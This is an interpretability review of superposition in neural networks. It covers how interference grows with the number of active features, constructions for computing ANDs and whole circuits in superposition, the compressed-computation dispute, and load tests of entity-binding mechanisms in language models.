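Elhage and colleagues use "phase change" to mean a discontinuous change in the best weights. They looked for one in the smallest possible case, with two features and one neuron. They varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10, varied how often both features were active, and trained ten networks at each setting. The networks either dropped the second feature, stored it in the opposite direction to the first, or used the neuron only for it, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes.

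The one-neuron code for features that are always 0 or 1 shows where such a boundary comes from. Its expected squared error is 2p², because it gives the wrong value for both features when both are active. Shi and colleagues compare it with a code that keeps only the first feature and always reads the second as zero, which has an expected squared error of p. Opposite directions give the lower error until p = 0.5, above which dropping a feature is better and the best weights jump from (1, −1) to (1, 0). The lower error doesn't jump, because the two codes have equal error at that point, but its slope falls from 2 to 1.

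Comparing only two codes can leave out a third. Shi and colleagues describe a calculation by Tom McGrath, published as a comment on the original paper, for the one-neuron network without the constant b. The calculation shows that when both features are important and frequently active, the best weights can point in the same direction, so the neuron carries only the sum of the two values.

Larger networks can arrange features in more ways. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that the average number of dimensions per stored feature stayed near one half over a wide range of sparsity, because opposite pairs remained the best arrangement. The fraction of a dimension given to each feature clustered at values such as 3/4, 2/3 and 2/5, which correspond to tetrahedra, triangles and pentagons. When they made one of the five features in a pentagon rare enough,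 the network abruptly stopped storing it and arranged the other four as two opposite pairs. They suspect that some of this geometry is specific to the toy model.

### Testing a fixed network and retraining it

Each point in these experiments is a newly trained network, so the phase changes don't show how an existing mechanism performs at a new density.

The two-feature example shows how far a fixed network and a retrained one can differ. Suppose training at p = 0.1 has produced the opposite-direction code, with an expected error of 0.02. A tester who keeps the weights and raises p to 0.8 will measure an error of 2 × 0.8² = 1.28. A tester who retrains at p = 0.8 will get the code that drops the second feature, with an error of 0.8. The fixed network keeps the same mechanism throughout, so its error follows 2p² with no change at p = 0.5. The retrained network has a lower error because it uses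 a different mechanism.

The smooth rise holds for any fixed network with independent features. Let E_k be the network's average error on inputs with exactly k active features. When the weights are fixed, E_k is a constant, and changing p only changes how often each k occurs. The overall error is

Σ_k C(d, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᵈ⁻ᵏ E_k

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. This is a polynomial in p, so it can be steep but can't jump. E_k itself may still differ sharply between one value of k and the next, which a plot against p would blur.

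Retraining is still useful as a comparison. If a retrained network does well at a load where the fixed one fails, the width was sufficient and the old weights were unsuited to the new inputs. If both fail, the layer may be too narrow, although poor training could also be the cause.

### Interference at a given load

How fast E_k grows depends on how the feature directions overlap. Random directions of length 1 are a convenient baseline. With these directions and k active features of value 1, the readout of an inactive feature has a standard deviation of √(k/m), as in the earlier example with 1,000 dimensions.

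The formula holds because each overlap has a variance of 1/m. If we rotate the axes so that the first axis lies along w_i, the overlap of w_i with another direction is that direction's first coordinate. The squares of that direction's m coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same average, so each averages 1/m.

An active feature's readout is 1 plus interference from the other k − 1 active features. The table gives average counts per input for 1,000 features, assuming that a later step treats any readout above 0.5 as "present" and that the interference follows a normal distribution.

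| Active features k | Width m | √(k/m) | Inactive features read as present | Active features missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 0.2 | 6 | 0.01 |
| 25 | 100 | 0.5 | 155 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.5 | 158 | 0.5 |

Raising k from 4 to 25 has the same effect on the noise as cutting the width m from 100 to 16, because the noise depends only on the ratio k/m. Either change multiplies the standard deviation of the noise by 2.5 and the number of false detections by about 25. At k = 25 and m = 100, the network correctly detects about 21 features and wrongly reports 155 more.

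A higher threshold helps only at the light load. At 0.7, the case with k = 4 and m = 100 has about 0.2 false detections and 0.2 misses per input. With k = 25, the same threshold leaves about 79 false detections and misses 7 of the 25 active features. A network's own filter is the negative constants in b. Training fits these constants to the loads in the training data, so the filter may be too weak when a tester activates more features.

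The normal approximation is good in the settings where researchers have checked it. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, simulated random directions with 512 to 4,096 features, 2 to 24 of them active, and widths from 64 to 512, running 40,000 trials per combination. A trial failed if the error on any feature exceeded a chosen tolerance. The predicted failure rate approached the observed one as failures became rare. The row with m = 16 lies outside the tested range, but its threshold is only one standard deviation from zero, where the approximation is more robust than far out in the tail.

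Trained directions can interfere less than random ones by spreading out more evenly. The minimum total overlap given earlier corresponds to a mean squared overlap of (d − m)/(m(d − 1)), compared with 1/m for random directions. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) use this minimum to estimate the interference in trained networks in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*. For 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, reaching the minimum would cut the interference variance by only 10%, which would lower the false detections at k = 4 from about 6 to about 4. In 500 dimensions, it would halve the variance. Guo and colleagues also treat interference as normally distributed, and they acknowledge that this ignores the fine structure of the directions and overestimates how much interference gets through the ReLU.

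Besides spreading feature directions out, training can adapt them to the combinations of features in the data. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which may have similar directions because they usually occur together. This overlap makes each feature easier to read when both are present, but it causes errors in "Christmas in July". A test that increases load by combining features at random may therefore produce more interference than the random-direction estimate, even though ordinary inputs produce less.

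### Interference weights

The same overlaps appear as unwanted connections when a researcher draws the network's circuit. Multiplying out the two steps of the toy network gives

f̂ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

so the overlap w_i · w_j acts as a weight from input feature j to output feature i. The task only calls for each feature to affect its own output. With 1,000 random directions in 100 dimensions, there are 1,000 weights of size 1 that do this, and 999,000 others with a typical size of 0.1.

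Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call the unwanted weights interference weights and consider two definitions. The first defines interference as the difference between a weight and the ideal weight that the connection would have without superposition. The second is based on how much the loss increases when a single weight is removed, and counts a weight as interference if its removal does not increase the loss. They describe their note as very preliminary and ask readers to place little confidence in its claims.

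The first experiment compared two networks trained from different random starting points, each with 100 features, 20 dimensions and a 2% chance of each feature being active. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. After longer training, the useful weights matched perfectly, but the interference weights still differed. A tester with two separately trained copies of a toy network can therefore compare their weights to find which connections belong to the task.

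Size alone doesn't always identify interference weights. Olah and colleagues built a second toy network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, in which each output depends on several inputs. In this network, interference weights overlapped in size with the other weights. Computing either of their definitions of interference weights for every pair of features in a large language model would be impractical, so they tested substitutes that need less computation, such as the average size of a weight's effect.

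The researcher's choice of inputs for making this distinction matters for a load test. With one active feature, each output receives at most one interference weight, and the ReLU can often remove its effect. With 25 active features, each output receives 24 or 25 interference weights. A circuit drawn without these weights could therefore match the network well on inputs with few active features but omit the main cause of error on inputs with many. Olah and colleagues think that research on a model's alignment can probably ignore interference weights, but they say this assumption needs serious scrutiny.

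Correlated features make the problem worse. Olah and colleagues trained a network on two sets of 100 features. Each input had two active features, both from the same set. The weights between the sets varied more than the weights within them, and some were very large and negative. Training did not push these weights to be small because they never caused an error. If a tester activated features from both sets, the result would depend on these weights.

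### How the decoder changes the required width

A readout that takes one measurement along each direction can miss information in the activations. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate two requirements that researchers often treat as the same, that the activations are a weighted sum of feature directions and that a fixed linear map can read each feature back. They then ask how wide the layer must be for every combination of up to k active features, with values between −1 and 1, to be readable within a tolerance ε.

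For one linear map, a width m on the order of k² log d is enough, and a width on the order of (k²/log k) log(d/k) is necessary. The k² factor comes from the worst combination of active features. A typical overlap has a size of about 1/√m, and overlaps with random signs partly cancel, which gives an error of about √(k/m). In some combinations, however, every overlap shifts the readout in the same direction, and the error is about k/√m. For k = 25 and m = 100, the error is then 2.5 instead of 0.5. Keeping k/√m below a fixed tolerance requires m to grow with k².

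A layer is wide enough if it can hold feature directions whose overlaps all stay below ε/k, because any k overlaps then add up to no more than ε. The necessary width is harder to establish, because a network may read a feature along a different direction from the one it writes. Garg and colleagues show that in a layer that is too narrow, every large group of features contains a pair in which one feature noticeably disturbs the readout of the other. There are therefore so many such pairs that at least one readout has k features pushing it in the same direction. Adding a constant and an activation function such as ReLU after the linear map doesn't change the limit much.

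This lower limit is a result about very large numbers of features. Its proof requires ε to exceed k^{3/2}√5/√d, so with d = 1,000 features and a tolerance of ε = 0.5, the proof only covers k up to 3. It doesn't show that the network in the table needed a particular width.

The requirement is much weaker if the readout only has to work for most combinations. For a given set of active features and random directions, Vompa proves that a width of (2k/ε²) ln(2d/δ) keeps every error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, if there is no other noise. With 1,000 features, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this is 391 dimensions for k = 4. The bound is conservative, since the normal approximation puts the chance of failure at that width below 0.1%. For k = 25, the formula gives 2,441 dimensions, more than the 1,000 needed to give each feature its own dimension.

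Sparse optimisation can handle every combination of active features with less width. It looks for the feature values with the smallest total absolute size that would produce the observed activations. With suitable directions, this recovers any k active features exactly at a width on the order of k log(d/k), a classical result that Garg and colleagues use for comparison. With d = 1,000 features, raising k from 4 to 25 multiplies k log(d/k) by about 4 and k² by 39. *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (2011) proves that the logarithm is unavoidable if recovery must also work for inputs that are only approximately sparse.

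The ReLU readout in the toy model is a weaker decoder than a sparse recovery algorithm. Elhage and colleagues point out that the readout has only a single linear step and a nonlinearity, whereas a sparse recovery algorithm can perform arbitrary computation. A tester can use this difference to locate a failure. If sparse optimisation recovers the features from a heavily loaded layer but the network's own readout doesn't, the activations still contain the information and the failure is in the readout.

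This check is much harder in a language model, because sparse optimisation requires known feature directions. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) calls that assumption unrealistic and recommends methods that also learn the directions from the data. Standard SAEs learn the directions, but they compute the coefficients in a single step. Vompa argues that they therefore share the limits of linear readouts, while a transformer with several layers could in principle search iteratively. If so, a language model under heavy load might use features that an SAE fails to find.

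### Narrower networks

Guo and colleagues trained networks of different widths on 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, one with directions of substantial length and one with directions of near-zero length, even though all the features had identical statistics. As the width grew, more features moved into the first group until the network represented all of them.

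This transition is gradual, unlike the jumps in the networks with one or two dimensions. The share of represented features rises continuously to 1, and what changes at the critical width is how the loss depends on load. Dropping a feature costs the same at any width, while keeping it causes interference that shrinks as the layer gets wider. The two costs become comparable at a width proportional to

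k̄ log(d/k̄)

where k̄ is the average number of active features. For 10,000 features, this expression is about 265 at k̄ = 50 and about 461 at k̄ = 100, to be multiplied by a constant that depends on how much the feature values vary. It has the same form as the width for sparse optimisation, although the network uses only a ReLU readout. The requirements differ, since training minimises the average error and can accept failures on rare combinations.

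Well below the critical width, the loss comes mostly from dropped features and is proportional to k̄, so doubling the number of active features doubles the loss. Well above it, the loss comes from interference and grows roughly as k̄², because there are more active features to read and each is subject to more interference. At k̄ = 50, doubling the number of active features multiplies this loss by about 3.5. These increases are for networks retrained at the higher density. A fixed network, whose constants in b suit the lower density, would probably do worse.

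The effect of width also depends on whether the network has dropped features. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) controlled this by changing a training term that either shrinks the feature directions or pushes them towards length 1. When the network represented all the features, the loss was inversely proportional to the width for a wide range of feature frequencies, because the squared overlaps between feature directions are also inversely proportional to the width. Halving the width therefore doubles the loss. When the network represented only the most common features, the loss depended on how often the missing ones occurred. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i^1.2, the theory predicts that halving the width raises the loss by only about 15%.

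A weak response to narrowing can therefore mean that the network has dropped features rather than that it is robust. Guo and colleagues found that when some features are more frequent than others, networks represent the frequent ones first. A narrow network then leaves out the rare features, which contribute little to the average loss.

Evidence from language models is limited but broadly consistent with this picture. Shi and colleagues report that Liu's group fitted the loss of open-weight models against their width and found that it fell as a power law with exponent 0.91, close to the predicted 1. Shi and colleagues caution that this match doesn't identify interference as the cause throughout the network. Guo and colleagues cite an experiment in which Nilesh Sarkar and Dawar Jyoti Deka trained narrow networks to imitate a language model. The loss stopped at a floor in networks below a critical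 width, which has the same k̄ log(d/k̄) form. Sarkar and Deka attribute the floor to dropped features.

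## How many active inputs a shared computation can bear

The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues only have to return the features they receive. A layer in a working network also has to combine them. To recognise the name "Michael Jordan", for example, it needs an output that is on only when "Michael" and "Jordan" are both present. This is the logical operation AND, the standard test case in the theory of computation in superposition, where a network evaluates more functions than it has neurons.

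### Why computing takes more neurons than storing

Storing features takes few neurons because almost any set of random directions works. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, point out that about log N neurons can represent N features if few are active at once. They prove that computing N features takes far more neurons, at least on the order of √(N log N). The bound covers networks that compute N chosen ANDs and networks that only reorder N features.

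The proof counts how much information the weights must hold. Suppose a layer with 1,000 inputs has to produce 1,000 ANDs in a fixed order. There are 499,500 possible pairs of inputs, so it takes about 19 bits to specify one AND and about 18,900 to specify all of them. If each weight holds 4 bits, a layer with n neurons and n² weights needs at least 69 neurons. Random directions for storage require none of this information, because they don't depend on the task.

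The bound holds for any activation function, but it assumes square weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight. It applies even when at most two inputs are active, and it doesn't get stronger when more are. Having more active inputs only adds difficulty when someone tries to build the network.

### A construction for two active inputs

Adler and Shavit's construction computes N ANDs exactly with about √N log N neurons, close to their lower limit. In the simplest case, each input belongs to only one AND. The network assigns each AND a small random set of neurons and sends both of its inputs to that set. Each neuron in the set subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it gives 1 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. Sets for different ANDs overlap, which causes stray activity. The network reduces this activity by averaging over each set, then removes the rest with a threshold. Inputs that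 belong to many ANDs need other methods, including a separate gate that detects when two such inputs are on together.

The basic construction assumes that at most two inputs are active. To handle k active inputs out of d, Adler and Shavit multiply its size by a factor of order k·2ᵏ·log d. Random splitting can produce such a factor. Suppose we make many copies of the network and delete each input from each copy with probability 1/2. For any two of the k active inputs, a given copy keeps both and deletes the other k − 2 with probability 1/2ᵏ, and the two-input construction works in that copy. There are up to about dᵏ possible sets of active inputs, and covering every pair in every set takes roughly 2ᵏ × k log d copies, plus a check that ignores copies with more than two active inputs.

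The factor k·2ᵏ is 8 for two active inputs, 64 for four and 10,240 for ten. Adler and Shavit list this exponential growth as a limitation, but they don't prove that it is unavoidable.

### Six ANDs from four neurons

A small example shows what a third active input can do. Take four inputs a, b, c and d, each 0 or 1, and four neurons that each read three of them:

N₁ = ReLU(a + b + c − 1)

N₂ = ReLU(a + b + d − 1)

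N₃ = ReLU(a + c + d − 1)

N₄ = ReLU(b + c + d − 1)

Every pair of inputs shares two neurons, and the readout for that pair is the average of those two neurons. For example, the readout for "a and b" is (N₁ + N₂)/2. Four neurons therefore provide readouts for all six pairs.

| Number of active inputs | Readout for a pair that is on | Readout for other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 or 0.5 |
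| 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | none |

With a threshold of 0.75, the network makes no mistakes when one or two features are active. When a, c and d are on, N₁ and N₂ both equal 1, so the network outputs "a and b" although b is off. It also outputs "b and c" and "b and d", so three of its six positive outputs are false. A threshold of 1.25 would fix these errors but miss every correct pair when only two inputs are active.

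A tester who used at most two active inputs would find a perfect AND circuit. The circuit fails with three active inputs, but its weights and algorithm are the same, so the failure is interference, even though it appears all at once and always involves the missing input.

### How the error grows with load

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) uses a larger, random version of this idea to compute the AND of every pair among d inputs. Each input connects to each of m neurons with probability p = (log d)²/√m, and every neuron subtracts 1 from the sum of its inputs and applies a ReLU. The readout for a pair averages the outputs of the neurons connected to both inputs.

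If one input of the pair is on, it cancels the −1, and each of these neurons outputs the number of other active inputs connected to it. The readout should be 0, but with k active inputs it averages (k − 1)p. For p = 0.05, this is 0.15 with four active inputs and 0.5 with eleven. With eleven, a fixed threshold of 0.5 would give a false positive for roughly half of the pairs that have one input on. When both inputs of a pair are on, the readout averages 1 + (k − 2)p, or 1.45 with eleven active inputs, so a higher threshold could still separate the averages. As in the toy networks, a readout fitted at light load can fail on activations that a new readout could still use.

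Hänni and colleagues prove a looser bound on this error, proportional to k²(log d)²/√m. To keep that bound constant as k grows, the width m must grow in proportion to k⁴. But they hold k fixed while d grows, so the theorem doesn't predict the load at which a particular network fails.

If each input has its own coordinate, a width that grows only as a power of log d is enough to compute the ANDs. This width is far below Adler and Shavit's lower bound, but it excludes the weights that read each AND from the neurons. When the inputs are themselves in superposition, the required width, ignoring logarithms, is about √d according to the theorem and d^(2/3) according to the abstract.

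Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report much milder growth in *The Ball and the Box*. They store d features along random directions and give every AND its own threshold unit, which reads the sum of the two feature directions. They count only the width of the stored activations, not the units that compute the ANDs. For random inputs with k active features, and d far larger than k, all ANDs are correct with high probability once the width exceeds about 8k log d. Choosing the best threshold lowers this to about 2k log d.

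These formulas describe the limit of very large networks, but they give a rough idea of scale. With 10,000 features and the threshold halfway between one and two active inputs, the fuller formula gives about 4,700 dimensions for 25 active features and about 10,000 for 50, which is as many dimensions as features.

Li and colleagues also found that driving the expected number of errors to zero can take twice the width needed to make almost every input error-free. The errors cluster because ANDs share features. If interference makes one absent feature look present, its ANDs with all 25 active features can fail together. A load test should therefore report the share of inputs with any error alongside the average number of errors, because a few inputs with many errors can dominate the average.

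### Many circuits in one network

*Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) extends the approach from single ANDs to whole circuits by compressing many small networks into a large one that can run a few of them at a time. Its calculation of how errors pass from layer to layer was wrong, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* changes the construction to keep the errors under control.

The corrected version has T circuits, each s neurons wide, in a network m neurons wide, with k circuits active. Each circuit neuron has copies on several network neurons, and the copies of neurons from two different circuits overlap in at most one place. In layer 1, active circuits leak into inactive ones that share neurons with them. In layer 2, the weights of the inactive circuits carry some of this signal back into the active circuits as noise. By layer l, the typical error in an active circuit is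 of order

(s/m) √((l − 1)kT)

The total number of circuits T appears in the formula because a circuit's weights stay in the network when it is inactive. Keeping even the worst errors small limits T to about m²/(k²s²), ignoring logarithms, so doubling the number of active circuits cuts the number that fit to a quarter. This estimate treats the errors as normally distributed and assumes that inactive circuits do not respond to small inputs. The estimate also implies that an experiment with a single computational layer misses the largest source of error.

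The four constructions make different promises, so their growth rates don't contradict one another.

| Construction | What it computes | Inputs it covers | Width counted | Growth of width with k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adler and Shavit | N chosen ANDs, exactly | All with up to k active | Every layer | k·2ᵏ |
| Hänni and colleagues | All pairwise ANDs, within a tolerance | All with up to k active | Neurons, without final readouts | k⁴ keeps the error bound fixed |
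| Li and colleagues | All pairwise ANDs | Random, with high probability | Stored activations only | Roughly k |
| *Circuits in Superposition 2* | T separate circuits over several layers | Up to k active circuits, by estimate | Every layer | Roughly k |

*Rotations in Superposition* tested the corrected construction with hand-written weights. Each circuit rotated a two-dimensional vector by its own fixed angle in each of six layers, but only if an on/off indicator was 1. With four neurons per circuit and 1,000 neurons per layer, 250 circuits would fit without sharing. At about 500 circuits, it was already hard to keep the noise from ruining the computation within the first few layers. In the discussion below the post, one author says that the construction works when T(s/m)² is below 0.004. At this width, that limit is exactly 250 circuits, which leaves no room for superposition.

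The main failure occurs when noise switches on the indicator of an inactive circuit. The indicator passes through a step that returns 0 for values up to 0.25, which removes small errors. Larger errors get through, and the wrongly activated circuit adds noise that can switch on others. The raw error inside a network can therefore jump at a certain load even though the weights and intended computation stay the same. This makes a sudden rise in readout error weaker evidence of a new mechanism.

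### The compressed-computation dispute

These networks are all designed by hand. In 2025, Braun and colleagues presented a trained network that seemed to compute in superposition. It had 100 inputs and 50 ReLU neurons, and was trained to return x + ReLU(x) for every input x. Inputs were usually 0 and otherwise random numbers between −1 and 1. A residual connection, which carries the inputs past the neurons, supplied the x, so the neurons only had to add ReLU(x).

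The obvious solution without superposition assigns one neuron to each of 50 inputs and ignores the other 50. The average of ReLU(x)² over the range from −1 to 1 is 1/6, so ignoring half the inputs gives an average loss of 1/12, or 0.083, per active input. The trained network reached a loss of about 0.06 and treated all 100 inputs alike.

Bhagat and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this advantage to the residual connection. It passed the inputs through random directions that were not quite perpendicular, so a little of every input leaked into the other outputs. For the neurons, this was equivalent to a task with the target

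ReLU(xᵢ) + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ xⱼ

where the matrix M describes the leakage. They trained a simpler network on this target and could then change M directly. With M set to zero, the network no longer beat the loss of 0.083. For small M, the loss fell almost in proportion to the size of the leakage.

The leakage might still have mattered only because it helped training find a good solution, as Braun and colleagues had suggested. To test this, Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with leakage and then continued training without it. The loss immediately rose to 0.083 or higher. The neurons' weights also lay mostly in the 50 directions associated with the positive eigenvalues of M, and weights calculated from M without any training beat the simple solution for some sizes of leakage. Bhagat and colleagues did not fully work out the trained network's mechanism, but the experiments with M set to zero are strong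 evidence that its low loss didn't come from computing 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons.

Varying the input density revealed two kinds of solution. Networks trained with each input active less than about 5% of the time spread every input over several neurons. They did well on sparse inputs and worse on dense ones. Networks trained with each input active more than about 20% of the time used a separate neuron for each of half the inputs and approximated the other half with a constant offset. Their loss per active input stayed constant on sparse inputs and was lower on dense ones.

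Braun and colleagues evaluated each network only at the density it was trained on, and suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than one would expect. Bhagat and colleagues kept the weights fixed and evaluated each network over a range of densities, which distinguished the two solutions. Testing only retrained networks had concealed how the mechanism responds to load.

A 2026 follow-up, *Compressed Computation under L4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, accepts the criticism, removes the residual connection, and trains the network on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. An error of 1 on one output and errors of 0.5 on four outputs have the same total when squared. With fourth powers, the totals are 1 and 0.25, so the loss favors spreading the error across outputs. The network still computed half the functions and ignored the rest when trained on squared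 error. When trained on the fourth power, it computed all 100 about equally well, though it made every output somewhat too small.

In the new network, each input switches on its own set of five to seven neurons, and the output weights detect which set is active. Moving one input's activations onto another input's set made the network output the second input in every tested pair. Given the sets, a description with only three adjustable numbers came within 13% of the trained network's loss. These results are much better evidence of computation in superposition than the original loss figure.

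However, the network trained with an average of two active inputs. If each input's set consisted of six randomly chosen neurons, two positive inputs would switch on about 23% of the neurons, and ten would switch on about 72%. All six neurons in an inactive input's set would be on less than once in 10,000 cases with two positive inputs, but about once in eight with ten. This calculation ignores the strength of the activations, which the output weights can partly use to tell inputs apart. Even so, it is a good reason to test the three-number description on denser inputs before relying on it there.

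### From a construction to a trained network

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Hänni and colleagues argue that real networks may well use something like their design, because they can prove that every pairwise AND is readable from a sufficiently wide network with random weights. A tester can therefore read an AND from a network that never learned to use it, so a successful readout from a trained network is weak evidence for a mechanism.

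The evidence from trained networks is mixed. Adler and Shavit report that later work found small networks, trained in the ordinary way, that assign neurons to outputs by the method they had proposed. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks on all pairwise ANDs and found dense circuits, whereas Hänni and colleagues connect each input to a small share of the neurons. The training conditions may explain some of the difference. In preliminary experiments in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, one-layer networks developed sparse connections only after the experimenter added noise to the inputs to imitate a later layer.

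Language models may also contain fewer independent circuits than the theory allows. *Rotations in Superposition* describes very early results in which splitting the weights of models such as GPT-2 small into simple components rarely produced more components than a layer has neurons. Facts with the same answer can share a circuit. For example, a model doesn't need separate lookups for the capital of France and the location of the Eiffel Tower, because the answer to both is "Paris".

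Switching on more inputs at once can test whether a trained network uses a proposed construction, because the construction predicts particular mistakes. In the four-neuron example, switching on a, c and d should produce false ANDs with b and no others. A tester who has worked out which neurons serve which function in a trained network can likewise predict a false output, choose a third input that should cause it, and check whether it appears.

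## Retrieving one fact among many in a language model

A tester can control how many facts a language model's prompt contains, but can't switch on an exact number of features in the model. In the clearest load test so far of a published mechanism in a language model, Gur-Arieh and colleagues lengthened lists of facts such as "Ann loves pie" from three to 20.

### The account from short lists

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2024) showed that a model uses what they call binding ID vectors to mark items that belong together. In "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", the activations at "Pete" and "jam" carry one ID and those at "Ann" and "pie" carry another. The model answers a question by finding the item whose ID matches. These vectors often worked when Feng and Steinhardt moved them from one task to another.

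Several later papers argued that retrieval depends on the group's place in the list. They include *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) and *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash and colleagues, 2025). *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) describes the second paper's account as a two-stage process. As the model reads the list, it assigns each possible answer an ordering ID that marks its place. When the question arrives, the model determines which place the question refers to and retrieves the answer with the matching ID.

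In the tests on two or three groups that best supported this account, the model always had to retrieve the last item in a group. With only two groups, a test can't distinguish a precise record of position from a vague one, because a wrong answer can only come from the other group. Researchers still use such short lists. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) tests binding IDs on two pairs by subtracting the average vector for one ID and adding the average vector for the other.

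### Three mechanisms and how to tell them apart

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compare three mechanisms that differ in what the model holds at the end of the prompt. In the positional mechanism it holds the position of the relevant group, in the lexical mechanism it holds the word from the question, and in the reflexive mechanism it holds a pointer back to the answer.

The reflexive mechanism solves a problem with word order. Attention in these models only carries information from earlier words to later ones. In "Ann loves pie", the activations at "pie" can include information about "Ann", so the lexical mechanism can answer "What does Ann love?" The activations at "Ann" can't include anything about "pie", which comes later, so the lexical mechanism can't answer "Who loves pie?" For that question, attention first copies a pointer to "Ann" forward to "pie". When "pie" occurs again in the question,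 attention copies the pointer there from the earlier "pie", and then to the end of the prompt.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues separate the three mechanisms with pairs of prompts like this one:

| | Original prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Group 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Group 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Group 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
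| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Correct answer | tea | pie |

The experiment patches the last token's activations from the second prompt into the original one, and the model's answer identifies the mechanism. If the mechanism is positional, the patched activations specify group 2, and the model answers "jam" because group 2 contains jam in the original list. If it is lexical, they specify the word "Ann", and the model answers "ale" because Ann goes with ale in that list. If it is reflexive, they contain a pointer to "pie", and the model answers "pie". If the model still answers "tea", the patch had no effect.

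The effect of patching depends on the layer. In early layers, the last token doesn't yet hold the information needed for retrieval. In late layers, it already holds the answer from the second prompt, so patching just copies "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched each model at the last layer before retrieval, which was layer 18 in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B.

The model could also have answered "pie" because the patch copied the answer itself rather than a pointer to it. To check, the researchers changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the original prompt. If the patch inserted a pointer, the pointer would have nothing to point to, so they expected the model not to answer "cod". Patching at the chosen layer gave this result. The model did answer "cod" when they patched one layer later, which shows that it can name items missing from the prompt.

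In a separate experiment on Gemma-2-2B, Gur-Arieh and colleagues blocked attention instead of patching activations. When the answer came before the question word in its group, they blocked the question word's attention to its earlier occurrence in the list and to the token after that occurrence in layers 8 to 12. Accuracy fell to 6%. When the answer came after the question word, accuracy was still 90% with the question word's attention to the entire list blocked in all layers. This fits the proposed difference, since the model has to get a reflexive pointer from the list but can get the lexical signal from the question word itself.

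### Results with 20 groups

With 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answer when the patched position was at the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's answers, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms accounted for many of the others.

How much the model used each of those two mechanisms depended on the requested item's position in its group. Most of the tasks have three items per group, as in "John performed rock music on the piano". The model relied mainly on the reflexive mechanism to retrieve the first item, mainly on the lexical mechanism for the last, and on both for the middle one. Earlier studies that tested only the last item would have found little sign of the reflexive mechanism.

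Many answers in the middle of the list matched none of the three predictions, and these clustered around the patched position. Similarly, the positional mechanism raised the average logits for a broad range of groups around its target, whereas the lexical and reflexive mechanisms each raised them for a single group.

The 20% figure comes from a test that makes the mechanisms indicate different answers, which they don't do on ordinary prompts, so it is not the model's accuracy. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose the patched position so that it indicated the same answer as whichever of the other two mechanisms was dominant, Gemma-2-2B consistently gave that answer.

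The researchers ran the patching test on nine instruction-tuned models from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine models did two of the ten tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians. Only Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B did all ten. The pattern held throughout, although the positional mechanism was stronger in larger Qwen models. It also held when the phrasing varied between groups within a prompt, such as "is stored in box A" and "ended up in box Q".

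### From three groups to 20

In an appendix, Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the positional mechanism weakens steadily as lists grow, which comparing only short and long lists wouldn't show. They repeated the patching test for every list length from three to 20 groups, using Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B on the box and music tasks. Position worked well for the first and last groups at every length, but it explained less for the groups between them as the list grew.

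The extra tokens in longer lists don't explain this decline. Padding the shorter lists to the length of the 20-group prompt barely changed the results.

Studies of accuracy also suggest that competing content impairs retrieval more than length does. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reports that rival passages cause most of the drop in retrieval accuracy as length increases. In *Unable to Forget* (2025), models had to retrieve an item's latest value after the prompt had given earlier ones. Accuracy fell in proportion to the logarithm of the interference from these earlier values, in models from 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters. Neither study identifies the mechanism that fails.

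### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then tried to predict the patched model's answers from the three mechanisms together. Let i_P, i_L and i_R be the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. In the example above, these are groups 2, 1 and 3. The formula gives the item in group i the score

Y_i = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}

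N is the bell curve of a normal distribution centred on i_P, so the positional mechanism also raises the scores of nearby groups. The expression 1{i = i_L} equals 1 for the group that the lexical mechanism selects and 0 for every other group, and the reflexive term works the same way. The weights w_lex and w_ref can differ from one place in the list to another. So can the width of the bell curve, which for a list of n groups is

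σ = α(i_P/n)² + β(i_P/n) + γ

To fit the weights and α, β and γ, the researchers tried all 20³ = 8,000 combinations of the three selected groups. They ran 150 patches for each and averaged the model's probabilities. They fitted the formula on 70% of these averages and tested it on half of the rest.

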